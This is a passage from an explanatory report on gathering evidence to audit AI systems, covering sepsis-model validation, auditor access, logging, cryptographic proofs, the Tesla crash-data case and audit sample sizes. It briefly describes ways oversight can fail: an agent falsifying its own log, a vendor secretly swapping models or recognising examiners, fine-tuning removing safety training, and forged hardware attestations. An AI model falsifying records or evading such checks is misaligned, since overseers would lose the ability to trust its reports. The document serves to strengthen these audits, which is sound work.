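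The records could show that the model failed, but not exactly why. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one reason may have been the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection. To check that explanation, an outsider would need a list of the model's inputs. This is an example of the sixth step, since the question is still open and one page of documentation would take it further without the source code.

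Later studies confirm the poor result for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Independent testing can also support a vendor's claims. For Epic's model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, the review found an external figure of 0.79, close to Epic's own 0.80.

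The 2021 result does not describe Epic's current model. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients. All four health systems had first tuned the new model on their own patients, so the result may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

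The researchers used the same records to check whether the model worked equally well for patients of different ages, sexes, races and ethnicities. They found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. Each health system analysed its own data and did not share patients' data with the others.

Even a truthful performance figure for the revised model means little without the definition of sepsis and the scoring method behind it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the model on 198,494 visits and got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each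 hospital stay by its highest relevant score, and 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately. The first method gave six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24. That second ratio would matter more to a nurse who has to answer the alerts than the AUC of 0.86 that a vendor could truthfully advertise.

In both studies, the model ran silently, producing scores that staff did not see. A hospital can use this method to test a model before it affects anyone's treatment.

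Testing from records depends on knowing the outcomes. A hospital eventually learns, more or less, which patients had sepsis, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The method also depends on the deployer's cooperation, so a patient who suspected that the model had missed her sepsis could not have run any of these studies herself.

### The dispute over source code and weights

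The sepsis studies fit the argument of Kroll and colleagues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. They were responding to a common view among lawyers that transparency would solve the problem. Most people cannot read code, and even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. They cite Juniper security devices in which unauthorised code went undetected for years, although experts had reviewed the products.

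Machine learning makes the problem worse because the code shows only how the system learned, and the rule it applies comes from the data. A person who reads the published rule still can't tell whether anybody used it in her case. Kroll and colleagues would rather have companies design systems from the start so that they can prove which rule they applied, even while the rule stays secret.

Casper and colleagues appear to argue the opposite. They say that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot audit rigorously. There are too many possible inputs to try, so these auditors have to guess which ones matter and will probably miss failures that only strange inputs trigger. White-box attacks, which use access to the model's internals, are stronger because the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output. Auditors who can train the model further can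 also check whether a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Without access to the model's internals, she can only collect conversations in which it didn't. With access, she could train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, that is better evidence than the conversations that the model won't pander in this way. It isn't proof, since a better program might succeed, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

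The two papers can both be right, because a company can let an examiner look inside a system without showing it to the public. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that publishing the code will make a system accountable, but they also call black-box testing the least powerful of the available methods. Casper and colleagues oppose audits that rely on queries alone, and they don't ask companies to publish anything secret. Companies have an interest in blurring the difference between giving an examiner access and publishing. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying over the EU AI Act in 2021, said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. That may well be true of performance, but it doesn't follow that there are always better ways to find hidden flaws or the causes of an incident.

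Code and tests are often most useful together. Kroll and colleagues explain that if an analyst can tell from the code that a program treats a class of inputs identically, one test covers the whole class. Suppose the retailer's refund tool, which is ordinary software, never reads the customer's name. An examiner who has confirmed this from a few lines of code doesn't need to test the tool with different names. The language model that reads the customer's message does need those tests, because it receives the name and nobody can tell from its code how it uses it.

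Black-box tests are still the best place to start for most claims. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, they don't depend on how a system works inside, so a regulator could send the same test orders after the retailer switched to another vendor. The EU AI Act similarly lets authorities demand source code for high-risk systems only when they need it and other checks have proved insufficient.

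Internal evidence can also mislead. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a language model write audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using different kinds of supporting evidence. In one version, the evidence about a model's internals came from the wrong case. Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports in that version were largely correct but badly misused the evidence. Only three of the 39 contained a warning that the evidence was weak. The model that wrote the reports was small, and the policy passages already contained the information it needed, so this is only a weak argument against internal evidence in general. But the technical citations would have given readers more confidence in those reports than they deserved.

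### Looking inside without publishing

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deeper access. The "de facto white-box" interface runs an auditor's tests without letting anyone copy the weights. Alternatively, the company can supply a mock model and mock data, which the auditor uses to write and debug tests that the company then runs on the real system. For the most sensitive work, auditors can visit the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

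These interfaces are hard to design because, although a small part of the weights probably reveals little, certain intermediate results, such as the weights multiplied by the signals passing through them, could allow an auditor to reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a request and someone else decides. Without such a process, a company could call any awkward request a security risk.

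Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list more ordinary precautions, many of them common in other industries: accounts that expire, access limited to what each evaluator's task requires, a record of every file the evaluator opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents. They admit that these precautions take staff time that a company may not be able to spare. That is another reason to begin with the smallest request that could settle the question.

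### What disclosure can cost

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model for free and retrain it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. The company can't recall a published model or cut off someone who misuses it. Smaller disclosures can also leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design.

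Language models also memorise some of their training data, and people have got them to repeat passages containing names and contact details. This can happen through an ordinary chat window, but there a company can filter the replies and block an account that sends thousands of suspicious requests. Somebody with a copy of the weights can keep trying in private without those limits. If the training data included customers' messages or medical notes, the harm would fall on the people who wrote them.

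Publishing a rule can help people get round it. Suppose the retailer sends a refund request to a fraud team whenever a customer has returned more than five items in a month. If it published that number, a fraudster would stop at five and open a second account. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about the signs tax authorities use to choose whom to audit, but add that people game the signs that are easy to change. A lender that says it considers income takes less risk than one that reveals a quirk in its scoring, because few people can raise their income just to get a loan. A company that withholds a rule because people might game it should be able to name the signal and explain how somebody would fake it.

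Logs can expose the people in them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a debt has not agreed to let strangers read the conversation, and removing their name may not hide their identity if the conversation mentions an employer and a street. Explaining a single decision can also expose the person it concerns. Kroll and colleagues observe that the mere fact of a tax audit may be sensitive and may imply something about the person's finances.

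Confidential access largely avoids three of these problems. An examiner who reads the fraud rule under a duty of confidence doesn't help fraudsters, and one who tests a model through a restricted interface has no copy to sell or to search for training data. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk of this, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

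Users' privacy needs more care, because a stranger who reads a private conversation intrudes on the user even if he never repeats it. Often nobody has to read them. A regulator who wants to know how many November purchases the retailer's agent wrongly refused could write a query, watch the retailer run it on the logs, and take away only the totals. She might then read twenty of the conversations, with names removed, to check that the query counted the right purchases.

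Secrecy also has a drawback for the public, since outsiders have to trust an examiner whose evidence they can't see. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Publishing those details, with the date, the version and the conclusions, rarely endangers a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Epic already discloses more to some audiences than to others. According to Dutta and colleagues, its customers can see the full details of how it developed the revised sepsis model.

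## Keeping records and proving which system produced them

One log entry would settle the coffee machine complaint, provided the retailer made the entry, kept it and can show that nobody has changed it since 10 January. If the retailer never made the entry or has deleted it, the reviewer can't recover it by asking for more access.

### What a record needs

To reconstruct an event, a reviewer needs to know when it happened and which versions of the model, system prompt, tools and filters were running. She also needs the input, the material the system retrieved, the output, the actions that followed and anything a person did. An invented record of the refusal on 10 January fits all of this into ten rows and shows that the fault was an old document.

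| Field | Entry | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 January, 14:32:07 to 14:33:51 UTC | Which terms and software versions should have applied |
| References | Conversation 48213; order 77106 | Whether the reviewer has opened the right conversation |
| Model | Vendor's model, version of 2 December; randomness settings | Whether the vendor has changed the model since |
| System prompts | Retailer's version 12; vendor's version 4 | What each company told the model to do |
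| Tools and filters | Order lookup 3.1; refunds 2.0; filter 5, nothing blocked | Whether the model, a tool or a filter stopped the refund |
| Input | "I'd like to return my coffee machine" | What the customer asked for |
| Retrieved material | Order date 28 November; returns terms version 7, with fingerprint | Whether the agent had the right date and the right terms |
| Output | "The return period ended on 28 December" | What the agent told the customer |
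| Actions | Looked up order; closed request; issued no refund | What took effect, whatever the agent said |
| Human interventions | 14 January: complaints handler opened the agent's summary only | Whether anybody checked the decision |

The reviewer can decide the complaint from the entry for retrieved material, which shows that the agent was given version 7 of the terms. That version has no Christmas extension, and the retailer had replaced it with version 8 on 1 November. The agent got the purchase date right but applied a rule that was no longer in force. The record doesn't show why the retailer's server still supplied version 7, so the reviewer also needs the change log, which lists who loaded which document and when.

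A version number is useful only if somebody kept that version. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving every version of a dataset a unique identifier, and the same practice works for system prompts and terms for returns. Models are harder to keep available, because vendors retire old versions and a deployer usually can't store a copy. A retailer that expects disputes should ask how long the vendor will be able to rerun each version. The same version may give different wording when rerun, so the record should include the settings that control randomness.

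Companies are most likely to leave out the last row. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from how people and the system divide the work. Here the complaints handler read the agent's own summary and replied that the agent "followed policy". Without the last row, an outsider would assume a person had checked the decision.

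The vendor and the retailer each hold part of the evidence, so their records need a shared reference. The retailer's server can send the conversation number with every call to the model, and the vendor can store it. Otherwise somebody has to match the two logs by time, which is unreliable when the retailer handles dozens of conversations a minute.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Companies can easily misread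 this list as applying more widely. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, gives a very similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

These duties have not started. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, says the delay was partly because technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems,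 on quality management.

These duties probably won't apply to the refund agent, since the high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, are tasks such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The retailer still has reason to keep logs, because it may have to defend a decision. Six months is short for that, since a customer in England normally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

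### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The longer a company stores customers' messages, the more a thief or a curious employee can read. European and UK data protection law requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it. But if a retailer deletes January's conversations in July, a customer who notices in August that a refund never arrived will find no evidence.

Most of the rows in the sample record contain nothing private, which makes the conflict less severe. Terms, system prompts, version numbers and change logs describe the system, so the retailer can keep them for years. The customer's messages are sensitive, but the retailer could delete their text after, say, a year and keep the decision and the version numbers with the order, which it already stores for its accounts. If a customer complains, the retailer should not delete the conversation in question.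 A court can also override a company's deletion schedule, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs.

### Showing that nobody has altered a record

Kroll and colleagues objected to ordinary logs because somebody can rewrite them. Software can make rewriting detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same fingerprint for a good hash function.

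A hash chain links the fingerprints of records in order. If H is the hash function, the retailer's software calculates for each new record i:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Each fingerprint is computed from the new record and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on every earlier record too. Suppose the refusal is record 5,000 of 10,000, and a manager changes "version 7" to "version 8" in it. Then the fingerprint h(5,000) changes, and so does every later one, up to h(10,000).

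The manager could recalculate all of these fingerprints in a moment on a laptop, so a chain kept only inside the company doesn't protect against tampering by the company. The retailer has to send the latest fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. If an auditor received h(10,000) at midnight on 10 January, the manager's new chain would end in a different value and the auditor would see the mismatch. The auditor would not detect a change made before midnight. The company can therefore tamper undetected only until it sends the next fingerprint, and since a fingerprint is only 32 bytes, there is little reason not to send one every few minutes.

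To check record 5,000 against a chain's lodged value, the reviewer needs every later record, which means reading 5,000 other conversations or trusting someone who has. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software fingerprints each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until a single value remains, called the root, which the retailer lodges.

If four records have fingerprints a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). To prove that the third record belongs to the set, the retailer gives the reviewer that record, d and H(a, b). Without seeing the other three records, the reviewer calculates c from the record, then H(c, d), then the root, and checks that it matches the lodged root.

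About 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, are enough to prove that one record belongs to a set of a million, because each doubling of the set adds only one fingerprint to the proof and 2^20 is 1,048,576. The software should add a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it, because otherwise somebody could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. The random number also makes deletion possible, because the retailer can erase a conversation and its random number, keep the fingerprint, and still prove that the other records belong to the tree.

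A chain or tree doesn't prove that the company recorded every event or that its entries are true. If the retailer's server writes "version 8" but sends version 7 to the model, the chain preserves the false entry. An agent with permission to edit its own log can falsify an entry before the software fingerprints it, so a separate program should do the logging. A company can also leave out an embarrassing conversation, or keep two trees and show each to different people.

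Receipts make omissions easier to catch. If the retailer sends each customer the fingerprint of her record when the conversation ends, she can later ask for proof that it is in the tree, and the retailer cannot deny that the conversation took place. A second log can help expose false entries. The vendor's copy of the text its model received would contain the thirty-day rule from version 7, which would contradict the retailer's entry of "version 8".

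### Tying evidence to the system in use

The model named in an intact log may not be the one that ran. The entry "version of 2 December" is only the vendor's label, and a vendor could serve a cheaper model under the same name. There are four main ways to check.

| Method | What it can prove | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to model files | The file that an examiner opens today is the one the company fingerprinted earlier | The file, from everyone but the examiner |
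| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded software with a particular fingerprint | Weights, code and users' messages |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with committed weights produced this output from this input | The weights |
| Comparison of outputs | Two services behave differently | Everything except their answers |

A company makes a commitment by publishing dated fingerprints of its weights, system prompt and filter settings. After an incident, an examiner fingerprints the files the company presents, on its premises if necessary, and compares the results with the published fingerprints. Kroll and colleagues rely on such commitments in their proposal for companies to prove which rule they applied while keeping the rule secret.

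An ordinary fingerprint of a large model takes minutes at most. A commitment that supports mathematical proofs about the weights takes longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. The vendor only has to do this once per version, so the time required is not a serious objection.

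A company can still commit to one model and run another. It can also commit to several versions and later present whichever suits it, unless it has to say in advance which commitment applies from which date. A commitment is therefore most useful together with one of the other methods, which supply evidence about what ran.

Some processors support **attestation**, which lets an outsider check what software a machine has loaded. These processors contain a secret signing key installed at the factory. When the machine starts, the processor fingerprints the software it loads. The outsider sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed statement containing that number and the fingerprint. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the random number shows that the statement was made after the request. The processor also encrypts its memory, so even the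 machine's operator should be unable to read it.

The protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processors is fast enough for everyday use. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput when they ran language models in this mode. The loss shrank as the workload grew.

A fingerprint is of little use to a customer who doesn't know what the software does, so someone trustworthy must have examined that software. The fingerprint must also cover everything that matters. If the attested program fetches its weights or the returns terms from elsewhere without checking them, the operator can replace them and the attestation will still look valid. The customer's connection must also end inside the attested machine, or the company could attest one machine and answer from another.

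The hardware that produces attestations can also be compromised. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they connected equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company that owns its servers has and outsiders rarely do. Attestation therefore protects better against outsiders than against a dishonest operator, and an examiner who doubts the operator should want the machines kept in a facility the operator doesn't control.

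**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics and need no trust in the chip. The vendor expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations linking the input, the weights and the output, then produces a proof that it knows weights which match its earlier commitment and satisfy all the equations. The verifier checks the equations in random combinations, so a false calculation has a negligible chance of passing. The verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the proof is valid.

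Until recently, proving which model produced an output took too much computation to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model. Each proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer and keeps each part of the proof below 4 kilobytes, but its experiments used much smaller layers. The attention calculation, in which the model relates each word to the others, also became slower to prove as the layers grew.

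*Sable* (2026) reports much faster proving than zkLLM. It measures proving time per model parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on a 13-billion-parameter model, and *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model. At those rates, proving a 1,000-token conversation takes about six and a half minutes with zkLLM on the smaller model and 15 to 24 seconds with *Sable* on the larger one.

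Part of the gain comes from a faster processor, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a rival system that hides them, needs 0.56 picoseconds for each parameter the model uses on a token, by the same comparison. A vendor would be unlikely to pay to prove every routine reply, but it could prove a single disputed one months later if it had committed to the model and kept the exact input and settings.

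*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that needs less computation but gives up some secrecy and certainty. The vendor builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. The verifier then picks a path through the network, and the vendor reveals the values and weights along it so that the verifier can redo that part of the calculation. The proof is larger, about 3.4 megabytes against zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, but checking it takes 12 milliseconds. Each check exposes a small part of the model, and a vendor that cheated in only a few places might escape detection in one check, though probably not in many.

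A proof may also cover a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. zkLLM replaces some of the model's functions with approximations, whereas *Sable* fixes every rounding step. Even a perfect proof would not have helped the woman with the coffee machine, because it would have shown only that the vendor's model wrote the refusal after reading version 7 of the terms, which nobody disputed.

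Without cooperation from the company's engineers, an examiner can send the same prompts many times to the running service and to a reference copy, then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the service does so 50% of the time. With ten answers from each, that gap could easily be chance, but with a hundred from each, it is nearly three times the typical random error.

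*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a more general version of this idea to companies that sell access to Meta's openly published Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. In trials with deliberately altered models, the test typically caught the change about 77% of the time with an average of ten answers per prompt, which costs very little.

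If the model is secret, the examiner needs a trustworthy reference to compare the service's answers with, such as a copy that an auditor fingerprinted and the vendor runs under supervision. If the answers differ, the examiner still can't tell whether the vendor swapped the model, compressed it to save money, or added a line to the system prompt. Finding no difference is weaker evidence still, because a small change may be undetectable and a vendor that recognises the examiner can switch to the approved model. To make recognition harder, the examiner should send the prompts from ordinary accounts, mixed with ordinary traffic. The comparison can't identify the model that ran on an earlier date unless someone saved enough answers at the time.

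### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida lawsuit shows how much can depend on a record that a company has but says it cannot find. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

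After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla. The company can turn a snapshot into a video of what the car's systems detected and planned. Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and starting in May 2023, their lawyers asked Tesla for the data and the video.

The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records Tesla's answer that it had found the forward camera's footage and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. Tesla's servers index snapshots by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer and by a trip number. Tesla said it had searched for both numbers and found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. It also said it could not search the car's own computers, which it understood were in the Florida Highway Patrol's possession.

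The plaintiffs obtained those computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly because starting the computer could update its software and overwrite old data. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data himself, and he worked from a forensic copy of the unit's contents.

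He found the crash data within minutes. The car had marked its local copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do after sending a snapshot, but the data was still there. He also confirmed that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot within moments of the crash. Tesla then accepted that it had possessed the data all along.

He used the data to make the video that the plaintiffs' lawyers later played to the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in a little under two seconds and about 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending.

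The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data on purpose and asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case against the company or at least to treat the car as defective. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data. Some of the facts remain unclear. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Tesla's lawyer told them that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

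On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver 67%, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages came to $243 million. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that its handling of data after the crash could not show whether the car was defective beforehand. The plaintiffs had presented the missing data as grounds for punitive damages. Bloom ruled that the missing data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that Tesla's conduct suggested it knew about the defects. Tesla said this argument had inflamed the jury over a cover-up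 that, by the judge's own finding, had not occurred.

The objection has some force, since a company can lose a file and still have built a safe car. But if a company says it has no record and then turns out to have had it for years, it can hardly expect a jury to trust its other assurances. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

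Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. In July the Chamber and three other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) raises two issues, neither of which is the missing snapshot: whether Florida law allows a carmaker to be liable for a crash that a reckless driver caused, and whether the punitive damages are too high.

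The plaintiffs recovered the snapshot without Tesla's source code because a second copy had survived outside Tesla's control, along with the car's confirmation that the first copy had arrived. Most people who dispute an AI system's decision have neither. A customer who talks to a hosted chatbot has no copy of the system's records to give an expert, so she depends on the company to find them. The company should be able to search them by details she knows, such as the time and the order number, and not only by internal identifiers that may go missing. Even crash victims may no longer be able to recover such data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had since tightened its controls so much that he could no longer extract the data from a similar crash.

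## Deciding how many queries and records are enough

An authentic log from 10 January can settle one customer's complaint, but a regulator has to check many conversations to find out how often the agent wrongly refuses refunds. She will learn almost nothing if she checks too few, but asking for all of them will expose thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dispute.

The sample size she needs depends mainly on how rare a failure she wants to rule out. The company's size hardly matters. A random sample of 300 conversations is about as informative for a company that handles 20,000 a year as for one that handles 20 million.

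### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the retailer claims that its agent never gives out another customer's address. An examiner checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no disclosure. If the agent really discloses an address in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^n

After a clean result, the examiner wants to know the highest failure rate p that is still plausible. By convention, this is the p at which n conversations would have a 5% chance of all being clean. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean conversations the bound is 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations.

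| True failure rate | Clean random conversations needed to rule it out | Chance that a sample of 1,000 contains any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |

If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, a company can test a thousand conversations, find nothing and honestly report a clean result, while a million conversations a year produce about ten failures. Sometimes an outsider can get a much bigger sample. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to produce would contain about 200 such failures.

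Drug regulators use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example of its limits. If 6,000 patients take a drug for six months and none suffers liver failure, the trial has covered 3,000 patient-years, so the bound is one case per 1,000 patient-years. But if liver failure normally occurs once in 100,000 patient-years, the trial has ruled out only rates more than 100 times the normal one. Likewise, if the retailer's human staff disclosed an address once in 50,000 calls, 300 clean conversations would not show that the agent disclosed addresses as rarely as they did.

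Each group of customers has its own bound. If only 30 of the 300 conversations were in Polish, the bound for Polish speakers is about 10%.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on how reliably the examiner detects failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none. If the examiner uses software that recognises only half of all disclosures, 300 clean conversations provide only as much evidence as 150 with fully reliable checks, and the upper bound on the disclosure rate rises from 1% to 2%.

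Many claims allow some errors, unlike claims that something never happens. Suppose the retailer says that its agent decides at least 95% of refund requests correctly, and the examiner finds nine errors in 300 requests. The observed error rate is 3%, but the upper bound is just over 5%, so the sample doesn't quite establish the claim. With 18 errors in 600 requests, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper bound would fall to about 4.4%, which is low enough to establish it.

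### Comparing two groups

Testing for equal treatment takes more cases than many people expect. Suppose the agent approves 50% of refund requests in English and 40% of similar requests in Polish. To detect a gap between two approval rates p₁ and p₂, an examiner needs in each group about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from choosing 5% significance and 80% power, which are both conventional. At 5% significance, the test will wrongly report a gap one time in twenty when there is none. At 80% power, it will find a gap of this size four times in five when there is one. For rates of 50% and 40%, the formula gives 385 people per group and a slightly more careful version gives 388, so each group needs roughly 390.

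With only 100 people in each group, the examiner would miss a gap of ten percentage points about seven times in ten. A company that found "no significant difference" in a test this small would have learned very little. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,600 people per group, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

A large sample can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. With a million people in each group, a difference between 50% and 49.8% would usually pass the test, although few people would call it discrimination. Testing many groups creates another problem. An examiner who compares twenty pairs of groups at 5% significance has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the comparisons are independent and there are no real gaps. When the two sides agree on a pass mark beforehand, they should therefore specify which groups to compare and how large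 a gap would matter.

### Drawing the sample

This arithmetic assumes that every conversation had the same chance of entering the sample. If the retailer chose the conversations, it could leave out failures, and the 1% bound wouldn't be valid whether it chose 300 or 30,000. Complaints have the opposite bias, since satisfied customers rarely write in.

Somebody other than the vendor or the retailer should therefore draw the sample, and the tamper-evident records described in the previous section make this fairly easy. The retailer first lodges the fingerprint covering all the records for the period. The examiner then picks 300 record numbers at random, and the retailer hands over those records with proof that they belong to the set. If the retailer knew the numbers beforehand, it could alter those records before lodging the fingerprint. The examiner should also compare the total number of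 records with another count, such as refund requests in the payment system, in case the retailer left some out.

Records sometimes go missing. Counting missing records as failures is cautious, and it gives the retailer a good reason to look harder for them. If the retailer can't produce ten of the 300 and the rest show no failures, the bound rises from 1% to nearly 6%.

The conversations also have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred conversations with the same three customers, or 300 repetitions of one question, show how the agent treats those customers or that question, but they are much weaker evidence about how it treats other customers or questions.

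A random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter most. In the earlier example, the agent handled 1,000 refund requests and wrongly refused 30 of the 40 that fell under the extended Christmas terms. A random sample of 100 would contain about four Christmas requests, too few to judge how the agent handles them. The examiner would do better to check all 40 and a random 96 of the other 960. If she found 30 errors in the first group and none in the second, she would weight each group by its share of all requests and estimate an overall error rate of 3%. She would also see that all the errors she found were in Christmas requests.

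The sample should come from real use, because a test set reflects what somebody thought customers would ask. The vendor's test set, for example, may contain no orders from November. But logs cover only what people have already asked, so the examiner also needs tests to check new terms before customers do, or to send pairs of requests that differ only in language.

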